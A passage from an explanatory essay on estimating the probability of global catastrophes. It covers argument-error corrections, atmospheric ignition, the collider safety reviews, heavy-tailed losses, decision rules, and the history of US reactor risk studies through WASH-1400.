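This is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If refining the calculation lowered P(X|A) to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

Ord and colleagues offer some evidence that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. One statistical model of biomedical journals put the share of papers that deserve retraction between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. These are loose analogies, since a team of physicists can check its work for months. There is no comparable evidence for P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, so the thousandfold correction depends on a guess that it is 1 in 1,000. If it is 1 in a million, the total would be only 2 in a billion.

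When a report puts the probability close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher, although a flaw could also mean that the true probability is lower. Adding a second argument with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw reduces the chance that both are flawed to one in a million. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the result is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times the report's figure.

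"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk argument into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. A model can fail by leaving out part of a process that the theory covers. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. If each of the three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.999³, or about 99.7 percent.

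### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released by that fusion might then make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere burned.

Physicists used an energy balance to argue that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Hot gas loses energy as radiation, so the reaction can spread only if fusion heats the surrounding air faster than radiation cools it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in report LA-602, dated 1946. That was a year after the first bomb test, but physicists had done similar calculations during the war. In LA-602, the losses always exceeded the gains, even if nitrogen was far more reactive than the three had reason to expect. The margin narrowed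 at very high temperatures, which only bombs much larger than any then planned could produce.

Bethe (1946), who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, published a simpler version of the calculation. Air or water around a bomb would reach about 1 million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at 20 million degrees, the most probable reactions would produce heat at least 10²⁶ times too slowly to replace what was lost. Bethe argued that the extrapolation was safe because it went from normal laboratory energies down to lower ones, where experiments had always confirmed the theory. He treated the slow burning of stars, which contain the same elements, only as supporting evidence because the temperatures inside stars were themselves theoretical.

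A well-known figure for the risk that a nuclear explosion would destroy the Earth comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation put the chance slightly lower. Hans Bethe later replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

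Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds nothing in LA-602 from which to derive such a number. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". But Compton apparently never corrected the article, so Kent infers that he did give the figure. The magazine Nautilus is more doubtful, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. If the figure is genuine, it is evidence of how much risk Compton would have accepted, but not of how large the risk was.

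In the formula, Bethe's "impossible" means that P(X|A) = 0, so only the second term remains. The report acknowledged this by mentioning a remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way and calling for further work. But Bethe's margin makes the second term smaller than a flat 1 in 1,000 would suggest. An arithmetical error of a factor of a thousand would not change the conclusion, because a margin of 23 powers of ten would remain. Only a process that nobody had thought of, like the radioactivity missing from Kelvin's estimate, could have overturned it.

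### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

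*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reports that the usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues use as their main example of a failed model, is false. In that explanation, the designers supposedly overlooked that fast neutrons can split lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the bomb's fuel, and produce tritium, which fuses readily. The reaction was indeed poorly understood, since Los Alamos's figure for how readily it occurs rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Bates and Chadwick, who both work at Los Alamos, recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with separate codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in the treatment of materials under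 extreme conditions, and think the real cause may never be known.

Still, the experts who predicted Bravo's yield had every reason to be careful and were wrong by a factor of two. They relied on crude calculations and incomplete measurements, and nobody can now say which part failed. An error of that size matters a great deal to people living downwind, but it would not have changed Bethe's conclusion about the atmosphere. An assessor therefore needs to know both how likely an argument is to contain a mistake and how large a mistake would have to be to change the conclusion.

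### The collider reviews

Particle colliders smash atomic nuclei or protons together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva opened, some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth. One fear was that they might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets. Another was that a microscopic black hole would swallow the planet. A third was that the vacuum of space is not in its lowest energy state, so a collision might start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that expands without limit.

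*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* relied mainly on theory, which its authors thought sufficient to exclude any danger from strangelets. They also used the Moon's survival to calculate upper bounds on the risk, since cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing similar collisions there for billions of years. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate an upper bound of 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years.

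Kent objects to the way both groups first presented these bounds. With 6 billion people alive, a bound of 2 in 100 million allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious of the Moon bounds, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000. Dar and colleagues wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". That is 50 million times the planned ten years, so their bound allows 50 million × 2/100,000,000 = 1 expected catastrophe over that period, or a chance of 1 − e^(−1), about 63 percent, that the experiment would destroy the Earth within that time. After Kent's criticism, the review dropped its reassuring remarks about the bounds but still maintained that theory alone was enough. Kent stresses that this does not make the risk high, because a bound, like 3/n, is only the highest risk that the evidence does not rule out.

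*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) puts more weight on observation. A cosmic ray needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and its age of 4.5 billion years, that gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions. About 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in the LHC's two main detectors combined, so the Earth has already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. For all the stars in the visible universe, the equivalent is about 10³¹ programmes.

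If these were identical trials, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 per LHC programme from the Earth alone, and 3 × 10⁻³¹ from all the stars. The first of two problems with treating them this way is that nobody would be alive to record the Earth's destruction, so any observers would find that their own planet had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, corrected for it with a model of when planets form, and put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year.

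The second problem is speed. A cosmic ray hits a planet that is standing still, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through. Two beams that meet head-on can leave their products almost at rest, where the Earth could capture them. Ellis and colleagues deal with this in stages for black holes:

- Physicists expect microscopic black holes to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. There is broad agreement on this, though no experiment has detected the radiation directly.
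- If they did not evaporate, the closely related process that would remove their electric charge would probably fail too. Matter slows charged objects, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of charged black holes from cosmic rays, with no visible effect.
- If they were somehow both stable and neutral, dense stars such as white dwarfs would still have stopped them. In theories where black holes grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed those stars long ago.

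Ord and colleagues considered this staged safety case much stronger than a single argument, because each stage covers the failure of the one before, but they still thought it insufficient. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 requires the probability of catastrophe, P(X), to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw, P(X|not A), has to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no argument for a figure that low.

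A defender of the LHC could estimate the chance of disaster if the safety case is wrong. For a disaster to happen, the collider must be able to make black holes, and they must not evaporate, must lose their charge, and must grow quickly inside the Earth while sparing dense stars. If each of these four conditions has a 1 in 10 chance of being true once the safety case has failed, the product is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percent. These numbers are invented, and a single mistake in physics could make several of the conditions true together. But the example shows that the disagreement is about a probability that neither side can measure.

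One of the reviewers, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues in response that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is much greater than the estimate itself. Physicists are used to dismissing ideas that have a 1 percent chance of being right, but *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* warns that this habit is unsafe here, where even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming. Who checks the work also matters. Four of the LHC review's five authors worked for CERN, which was building the machine, and Kent recommends including experts with no stake in the experiment.

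The LHC has since run for more than a decade without harm. By the 3/n rule, that record adds almost nothing to the evidence from the stars. A more powerful collider needs a new analysis, and Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) began one in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed machine about seven times as energetic as the LHC.

### Heavy tails and the dismal theorem

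The examples so far have assumed that the size of the harm is fixed and only its probability is uncertain. Often an accident could be of any size, and the expected loss then depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the yearly probability of an accident killing at least 10 people is 1 in 100, and that this probability falls by a factor of 100 with each tenfold increase in deaths. Accidents with more than 1,000 deaths would account for only 1 percent of the expected loss, and an assessor could ignore them.

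Now suppose the distribution has a heavy tail, so that accidents become only ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Accidents with 10 to 100 deaths contribute about 0.23 expected deaths a year, as do those with 100 to 1,000 and each further tenfold range. The total is 0.46 if the assessor stops at 1,000 deaths, about 2 at 8 billion, and infinite with no upper limit. Most short records will contain only small accidents, so the average of past losses will usually be lower than the true expected loss.

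In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published an extreme version of this result, the "dismal theorem", in work on climate change. It has two main assumptions. The first is that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach total ruin. If consumption is c, the extra unit is worth c^(−γ), where γ is a positive number that measures aversion to loss. If we write c = e^(−z), so that a larger z means people are closer to ruin, this value becomes e^(γz). The second assumption is that people don't know how widely outcomes vary and must infer it from limited data. Even if outcomes follow a normal distribution, uncertainty about its spread gives the forecast a heavy tail, in which the probability of z falls only as a power of z.

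In Weitzman's model, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is the sum of e^(γz) × (probability of z) over all z, where z is the fall in the logarithm of consumption and γ measures aversion to risk. The probability of z shrinks only as a power of z, while e^(γz) grows exponentially, so the sum is infinite. Taken literally, this result means that society should give up almost everything now to have slightly more after a catastrophe, which Weitzman did not recommend. Assuming a minimum level of consumption makes the sum finite, but the result then depends heavily on the minimum the economist chooses, and evidence about ordinary years can't show which minimum is right.

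William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only under these special conditions. People accept small risks of death for modest gains, so they don't behave as if ruin were infinitely bad, and a formula that fits ordinary changes in income may not hold when income is near zero. Nordhaus also argued that societies can learn and change course before the worst happens. These objections refute the infinite result, though the last is weaker for a sudden disaster. The expected loss is still sensitive to where a finite cut-off is set. In the invented accidents, raising the cut-off from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion more than quadruples the expected loss.

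### Decision rules

Suppose a project would save 1,000 lives but might kill all 8 billion people. An assessor who follows expected value approves it if the probability of disaster is below 1,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 1 in 8 million. With the safety report's estimate of one in a billion, the expected loss is 8 deaths and the assessor approves the project. Allowing for the chance that the report's argument is flawed raises the probability to one in a million and the expected loss to 8,000 deaths, so the assessor rejects it. The decision therefore depends on the probability of disaster, which is the least certain number in the calculation.

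Under maximin, the assessor ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which means rejecting the project even if its probability of causing extinction is 10⁻⁴⁰. The rule also gives no answer whenever cancelling the project could conceivably lead to extinction too, for instance because its discoveries would have helped to deflect an asteroid, since both options then have the same worst outcome.

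Precautionary rules come in weaker and stronger forms. Under the weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious environmental damage. This rule allows action but doesn't specify how much. A strong form forbids a project until its supporters prove it safe. They can't meet that standard under the argument-error formula, because P(not A), the probability that their argument is unsound, is never zero.

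Ord and colleagues consider whether their own reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. They answer that nobody has described a plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it and not dropping it seem equally likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. That seems right, but calling something "plausible" is itself a rough judgement of probability. A precautionary rule that people can follow therefore has to rely on some of the probability judgements it was meant to avoid.

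In practice, people often set a maximum tolerable probability. Published suggestions for global catastrophes differ enormously:

| Suggested by | Maximum probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, according to Buck | About 3 in 1 million for the bomb project | Personal judgement in wartime |
| Ord and colleagues | About 1.5 in 10 million for the LHC | An illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths |
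| Price | About 1 in 10 million | Serious accidents per airline flight, as a crude upper limit |
| Kent | About 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | Existing policy on radiation hazards |

The units differ, but the highest figure is still about three billion times the lowest. Kent's limit does not account for the value of future generations, which would make it even lower. No record without disasters could confirm that a technology meets this limit, and a safety argument could do so only if the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, were as small as the limit.

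### Investigating and forbidding

Price uses the slogan "big bang, low bar" for the principle that the larger a potential loss, the less probable it needs to be to justify a precaution. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss L is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. This leads directly to the Pascal's mugging objection that anyone can keep naming a larger L until the principle seems to forbid almost anything.

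One reply is that C is much smaller for a safety review than for a ban. Suppose a review costs $1 million, banning the project costs $5 billion, and the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, each valued at $10 million. L is then $8 × 10¹⁶. If the review is certain to detect a real danger in time, it is worth paying for when the probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 80 billion. A ban is worth its cost only above 1 in 16 million. A claimed risk of 1 in a billion would therefore justify a review but not a ban.

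This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, because a mugger who multiplies L by a thousand lowers both thresholds by a factor of a thousand. Counting only people now alive caps L at 8 billion deaths, but many philosophers would also count future generations. It is more useful to check whether the larger number comes with new evidence. If someone raises the claimed death toll tenfold without any, the assessor has no reason to keep the probability the same. Reviewing a thousand unsupported warnings at $1 million each would also cost $1 billion. Price's advice to rely on expertise helps assessors choose which warnings to review. Unlike a mugger's threat, the collider fears came with mechanisms that physicists could analyse.

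A review is also less useful if it can't change the decision. If the LHC reviewers had found a gap in their argument, CERN would have had to choose between delaying a nearly finished machine and accepting a risk that nobody could calculate. Many experts give probabilities of AI disaster far above both thresholds in the example, so anyone who rejects their warnings has to dispute the probabilities themselves.

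## Reactor risk studies from 1947 to 1979: the documentary record

From the late 1940s, American officials wanted to know how likely a reactor disaster was, but for 25 years nobody could give them a figure they trusted. Wellock reports that in 1950 the government's reactor safety advisers said their worries would go away if someone could show that the probability of a disaster was one in a million. Nobody could, but regulators came to believe the figure anyway, and their belief affected which accidents engineers designed for and what research the government funded. A draft study contradicted the figure in 1974.

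### Distance as a safeguard

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee in 1947. The physicist Edward Teller led it. The committee worried most about the reactors at Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium for weapons and which it thought might run out of control more violently than their designers had imagined. It had no way to estimate the chance of such an accident, so it relied on distance. Bartel gives the formula:

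R = 0.01 × √P

Here P is the reactor's power in kilowatts of heat and R is the radius, in miles, of the area where nobody should live. Hanford's B reactor produced 250 megawatts, or 250,000 kilowatts. The square root of 250,000 is 500, so R is 5 miles.

The area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, so the formula requires the same amount of empty land per kilowatt for a reactor of any size. Hanford B needed about 79 square miles. A 3,000-megawatt reactor, a common size for the large plants utilities ordered later, would need more than 900 square miles, with a radius of 17 miles.

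The formula considered only the consequences of an accident, not how well anyone built or ran the reactor, so a safer design did not reduce the required distance. The committee defended this by saying that "in our present state of knowledge" it could not let people live any closer. But the circles around Hanford's reactors extended beyond the boundary of even that remote site. The committee asked General Electric, the contractor there, for "foolproof" safety devices, but the company never found any. The reactors kept running because the government needed the plutonium.

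In 1953 General Electric's head of statistics at Hanford proposed another approach in a memo called "The Evaluation of Probability of Disaster", which treated a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Nobody had seen the whole chain, but many of the links had been seen, so the company could estimate a probability for each link and combine them. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) used the same basic idea two decades later. Within eight months, General Electric concluded that it could not get realistic figures this way. Its staff struggled to imagine all the paths to failure, the failure records were in a form that didn't suit the statistics, and the statisticians and engineers didn't understand each other's fields. Better records and some training could fix the last two problems, but the difficulty of imagining every path is the missing-branches problem from the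 fault-tree experiments. In 1964 the company's staff admitted that they still had no working model.

### Credible accidents

Without probabilities, regulators relied on design-basis accidents, which they first called maximum credible accidents. The most demanding one arose because radioactive decay keeps heating nuclear fuel after a reactor shuts down, and the fuel will melt unless water covers it. According to *Book Review*, a review of Wellock's book *Safe Enough?* on the forum LessWrong, designers had to assume that the largest pipe in the cooling system broke in half, the outside power failed, and so did whichever single pump, generator or other active part mattered most. Even then, emergency pumps had to get enough water to the core, and the containment building had to withstand the burst of steam. Regulators eventually listed more than a dozen design-basis accidents.

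Engineers could build to a rule like this, and it gave them a reason to duplicate important equipment. Its weak point was the word "credible". Critchley explains in the glossary of *A New Treatment of Low Probability Events* (1984) that nuclear engineers called a sequence of events credible if it could run to completion, probably ending in a plant failure, though the definition had many variants. They called a failure incredible if its mechanism was beyond reasonable belief. The boundary between the two was a judgement of probability expressed in words whose meaning people could dispute.

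An NRC history of reactor siting disputes recounts the case of a reactor that Los Angeles planned to build at Malibu. The US Geological Survey gave a "very low" probability to the ground shifting along a fault there in the next 50 years. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff thought this sounded too much like the Survey's wording on Bodega Head, a riskier Californian site, and asked for "negligible" instead. Survey officials agreed, although the investigators who had studied the Malibu site were uneasy. A later Survey report explained that "negligible" meant very low. In 1966 the licensing board decided that the probability was too high to ignore and required a new design. The Commission's staff protested that the ground had not shifted for at least 10,000 years.

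By the 3/n rule, 10,000 years without a shift rule out only yearly probabilities above 3 in 10,000, or about 1.5 percent over 50 years. Whether that is negligible depends on what a shift would do to the reactor, so the two sides could not have settled their dispute by describing the probability with a different word. The commissioners upheld the board in 1967, and one remarked that 10,000 years was "not very long" in geological time. Los Angeles gave up the project in 1970.

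### The 1957 study and its unpublished update

The Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 worst-case study, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, is usually known by its report number, WASH-740. It estimated that an accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage if the safeguards failed. This estimate assumed that half the core of a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat escaped straight into the air, with no containment building to hold it back, and that the wind blew it towards a large population. Congress wanted the study while it was preparing the Price-Anderson law on liability for reactor accidents.

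To estimate the probability, the Commission polled experts. Bartel writes that one reason some refused to answer was that they thought giving any number would support the idea that the probability could be known. Wellock puts the result at around one in a million per reactor-year (one year of operation by one reactor), although individual answers varied very widely in both directions.

In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, Wellock's book likens WASH-740 to judging air travel by imagining a plane crashing into Yankee Stadium during the World Series. The comparison is fair if people read WASH-740 as a forecast, but Congress needed a worst case to judge how much liability cover the government might have to provide. Opponents of nuclear power also found the report very useful, and Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the Commission, called it an "albatross around our necks".

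In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the Commission asked for an update. One committee member expected new containment buildings and safety systems to lower the damage estimate. Frank Pittman, the Commission's head of reactor research, had warned that applying the same methods to larger reactors might well raise it. The new worst case was higher, at 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

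The Commission then looked for a low probability to set beside these figures. It got two estimates:

| Basis | Probability of a major accident per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Limited operating record | No more than 1 in 500 |
| Judgement, failure data and diagrams of the systems | Between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ |

The first estimate was an upper limit, as the words "no more than" indicate. Wellock points out that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year. The limit had to be high because the industry had only a few years of experience, and it was not evidence that accidents would happen that often. The second estimate was far lower. At 10⁻⁸, a reactor that had run since the time of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. At 10⁻¹⁶, the average wait would be about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The highest figure in the table is 20 trillion times the lowest,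 and the regulatory staff decided that the estimates were useless.

The two histories disagree about where these numbers came from. Wellock attributes the 1 in 500 to a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, and doesn't name the source of the second estimate. Bartel attributes the second estimate to "Research Planning Corporation" and leaves out the first. Wellock has the name right, since the catalogue entry for Mulvihill (1966), *Probabilistic methodology for safety analysis of nuclear power reactors*, lists Planning Research Corporation of Los Angeles. The only source Wellock cites for the passage is an earlier report by Mulvihill for the same firm. Most likely, the firm produced both estimates and Bartel included only the optimistic one. The Commission seems to have had both a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate and no means of choosing between them, but a reader of Bartel's booklet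 alone would think the contractor had simply been too confident.

The Commission never issued the update. It told the congressional committee that accidents at larger plants would have more serious consequences, and it refused antinuclear groups' requests to see the document. It released the papers only in 1973, when a lawyer for those groups threatened to sue and the concealment had itself become a scandal.

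### From molten cores to emergency cooling

While reviewing two large plants in 1966, Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, the Commission's advisers realised that a melting core might burn through the steel reactor vessel and then breach the containment building. Engineers named the problem the China syndrome, after a joke that the core would melt its way to China. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that officials could no longer argue that containment would hold in every case and that even the worst accident would therefore harm nobody outside. They had to concede that a severe accident was possible and argue that it was extremely improbable.

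Some advisers wanted stronger containment and more varied safety systems. General Electric wanted to make emergency cooling so reliable that a core would never melt, and wanted containment requirements relaxed in return. Clifford Beck, an adviser on the regulatory side, objected that this undervalued independent defences of different kinds. The Commission refused the trade, but a task force it had appointed endorsed the industry's plan for highly redundant cooling systems. The draft design rules also softened, from requiring in 1965 that containment survive a complete failure of emergency cooling to requiring only a "substantial margin" in 1967.

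The Commission also shifted its safety research from how molten cores behave to whether emergency cooling works. An industry group agreed that nobody needed to study extreme accidents, because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". This is the clearest case in the nuclear record of an expectation changing what people measured. Officials considered a meltdown not credible and largely stopped studying it, so they had less evidence that could have corrected the belief.

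In cooling tests on a scaled-down core, emergency water flowed back out through the broken pipe. According to *Book Review*, the Commission at first hid the results, hoping that further work would reverse them. In late 1971 its staff still put the chance of major core damage at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, an estimate that a later NRC report called highly optimistic.

With the same confidence, the Commission left the worst accidents, which it called Class 9, out of the environmental impact statements that a 1970 law required for each new plant. It judged their probability to be about 10⁻⁸ a year for each reactor. If that figure was right, the omission hardly mattered, because even an accident that killed 45,000 people would add an expected loss of only 0.45 deaths a year across 1,000 reactors. If the true probability was 10⁻⁶, the expected loss would be 45 deaths a year, which surely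 warranted discussion in an environmental statement. The Environmental Protection Agency pressed the Commission to support its estimate with more than judgement.

### A disagreement over emergency shutdown

A reactor has to shut down quickly when something goes wrong, for instance when the flow of water to its steam system stops. Engineers expected events of this kind about once a year at every plant. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the Commission's safety advisers, argued that the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 demands. With 1,000 reactors, that means

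1,000 reactors × 1 demand a year × 1/1,000 = 1 failed shutdown a year

General Electric put the probability at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 400 trillion. The Commission's staff agreed with Epler's 1 in 1,000, roughly 400 billion times higher. Stephen Hanauer, the Commission's technical adviser, called the company's figure "nonsense" and complained to superiors of "fake probabilities". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave estimates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

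An analyst can easily get a figure as small as General Electric's by assuming that safety devices fail independently. Five devices that each fail once in 1,000 demands would then all fail together once in 10¹⁵ demands. Epler's estimate allowed for common-cause failures, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. If a shared defect disables all five devices once in 100,000 demands, the true probability is ten billion times the calculated one.

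The estimate of 1 failure in 1,000 was also easier to test than the company's. About 3,000 successful shutdowns in a row would be good evidence against a failure rate that high, while testing the company's figure would take more than 10¹⁵ shutdowns.

All four American reactor makers maintained that a failed shutdown was not a credible event. The dispute lasted another 15 years, but it led the Commission's staff to write down a safety goal for the first time. The goal was that a major accident should have a probability of no more than one in a million, and any single type of accident no more than one in ten million.

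### Farmer's curve and Starr's question

A goal of one in a million applies equally to a small release of radioactivity and an enormous one. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, found the choice of design-basis accidents arbitrary and in 1967 proposed that the larger a possible release was, the rarer it had to be. He drew a graph with the amount of radioactive iodine released on one axis and the number of reactor-years between such releases on the other. A line across the graph separated acceptable designs from unacceptable ones.

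Deciding how much rarer a larger release must be is a value judgement. If a release ten times as large has to be ten times as rare, the expected release is the same at every size. Farmer thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the line to make large releases rarer still. In a comment under an NRC blog post, a British engineer who had used the curve in reactor design recalls that its first version had a slope of −3/2 and that Farmer later agreed to change it to −1. With a slope of −3/2, a release ten times as large has to be about 32 times as rare (10^(3/2) ≈ 32). This is one person's recollection, but it shows how a choice of slope that seems technical can determine how much weight a regulator gives to catastrophe.

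In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked "How safe is safe enough?" and tried to find a risk limit that would apply to every technology. Starr used records of accidents and disease, insurance figures for the value of a life, and estimates of benefit to work out what risks people already accepted. These calculations showed nuclear power to be safer than almost anything else, and Starr thought that overcautious experts had created a generation of "nuclear hypochondriacs".

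"How Safe Is Safe Enough?", a 1978 psychological study named after Starr's question, found that people also cared about dread and about the possibility of a disastrous year, which average deaths leave out. Starr's method also had a more basic problem. He could count deaths from cars and disease, but to include severe reactor accidents he needed their probability, which nobody had managed to estimate. Farmer's curve did not supply that estimate either. It set an acceptable probability, and the designer still had to show that the plant achieved it.

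### What officials wanted from the Reactor Safety Study

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished 1965 update. The Commission refused but promised a new study. Staff first planned a small project costing about $200,000. Then a court ordered the Commission to consider environmental hazards more broadly, the Environmental Protection Agency began its own study of risk, and some in Congress wanted to break up the Commission. The project grew to nearly 60 experts and several million dollars, and became the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it, and Saul Levine of the Commission's staff managed it day to day.

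Many sponsors of the Rasmussen study already knew what they wanted it to show. The Commission's chairman, James Schlesinger, hoped it would reveal that existing designs were far more cautious than necessary, and its general manager thought the study would "bury WASH-740". Commissioner James Ramey remembered the 1965 failure and resisted any estimate of consequences until Rasmussen had convincing probabilities. He joked that a single death in the results would turn him against the study. Ramey also added a section comparing reactors with everyday dangers such as cars and aeroplanes. Hanauer and Levine were more interested in a tool for regulators, although Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

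In May 1973 Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate that a core melt with serious health effects had a probability of one in a million, and that an accident with 1,400 early deaths would happen once in 10 billion years. Ramey agreed to go ahead. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then, and Wellock describes the estimate as "more judgment than method". In September, Rasmussen told Congress to expect a "fairly favorable" report. The Commission meanwhile added to its environmental statements that the study would deal with Class 9 accidents.

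This closely follows the cycle that van Lente and Audétat describe, in which people gain time by making a promise and then have to deliver a result. Here the promised result was reassurance, and the Commission was using it before the analysts had done the calculations behind it.

### How fault trees and event trees work

Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for a ballistic missile programme and illustrated them with a household water heater. The tank bursts if the relief valve fails to open *and* something keeps the gas burning: a faulty temperature sensor, a faulty controller *or* a stuck gas valve. If F is the burst, A the relief valve failure, and B, C and D the other three,

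F = A(B + C + D)

For small, independent probabilities, an analyst multiplies at each "and" gate in the fault tree and adds, to a good approximation, at each "or" gate. If each part fails once in 1,000 demands, the combined probability is 0.001 × 0.003, or 3 in a million.

An event tree starts from a first mishap, such as a leak, and works forward, splitting at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. The WASH-1400 team calculated the probabilities at these splits using fault trees, which work back from a failure to its causes. Wellock considers this combination the study's main innovation.

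Suppose a small leak happens once in 100 reactor-years and the plant has two emergency pumps, either of which could keep the core covered. (All numbers in this example are invented.) As in the earlier pump example, each fails once in 1,000 demands, so both fail together once in 1,000,000 if their failures are independent. Now suppose that 5 percent of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a maintenance error.

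Shared failures: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

Separate failures: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009

Total: about 0.000051, or 1 in 20,000

The total is about 50 times the figure for independent failures, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. Adding a third pump would hardly help. If the same maintenance error can disable all three, the probability that they all fail stays near 1 in 20,000, while an analyst who assumed independence would calculate 1 in a billion.

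People can also defeat the pumps. Suppose that in one leak out of 1,000 the operators misread their instruments and switch the pumps off. This is an "or" in the fault tree, so emergency cooling fails with probability 0.001 + 0.000051, or about 0.00105. The event tree then gives:

| Stage | Probability at this stage | Yearly probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 100 |
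| Cooling fails and the core melts | 0.00105 | About 1 in 95,000 |
| Containment fails | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 950,000 |

If a large pipe break happens once in 10,000 years and has the same chance of cooling failure, it leads to a core melt about once in 9.5 million years. The regulations concentrated on the large break, which is the more dramatic accident, but in this example the small leak causes a hundred times as many meltdowns because it is more common.

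Critchley, a nuclear engineer, considers it an illusion to predict such disasters from frequencies, because each is a unique event that belongs to no stable distribution. An event tree partly avoids this problem, because the analyst needs only the frequencies of leaks, pump failures and other recurring events, not that of the disaster itself. The objection is stronger for shared causes and human mistakes, which are rarer and more varied, and which determine the result in the example. One of the study's appendices dealt with shared causes partly by "bounding", which means calculating the lowest and highest possible values. The probability that both pumps fail is at least 1 in 1,000,000, if their failures are independent, and at most 1 in 1,000, if one pump never fails without the other. These bounds are certain, but the analyst must still choose a value within a thousandfold range.

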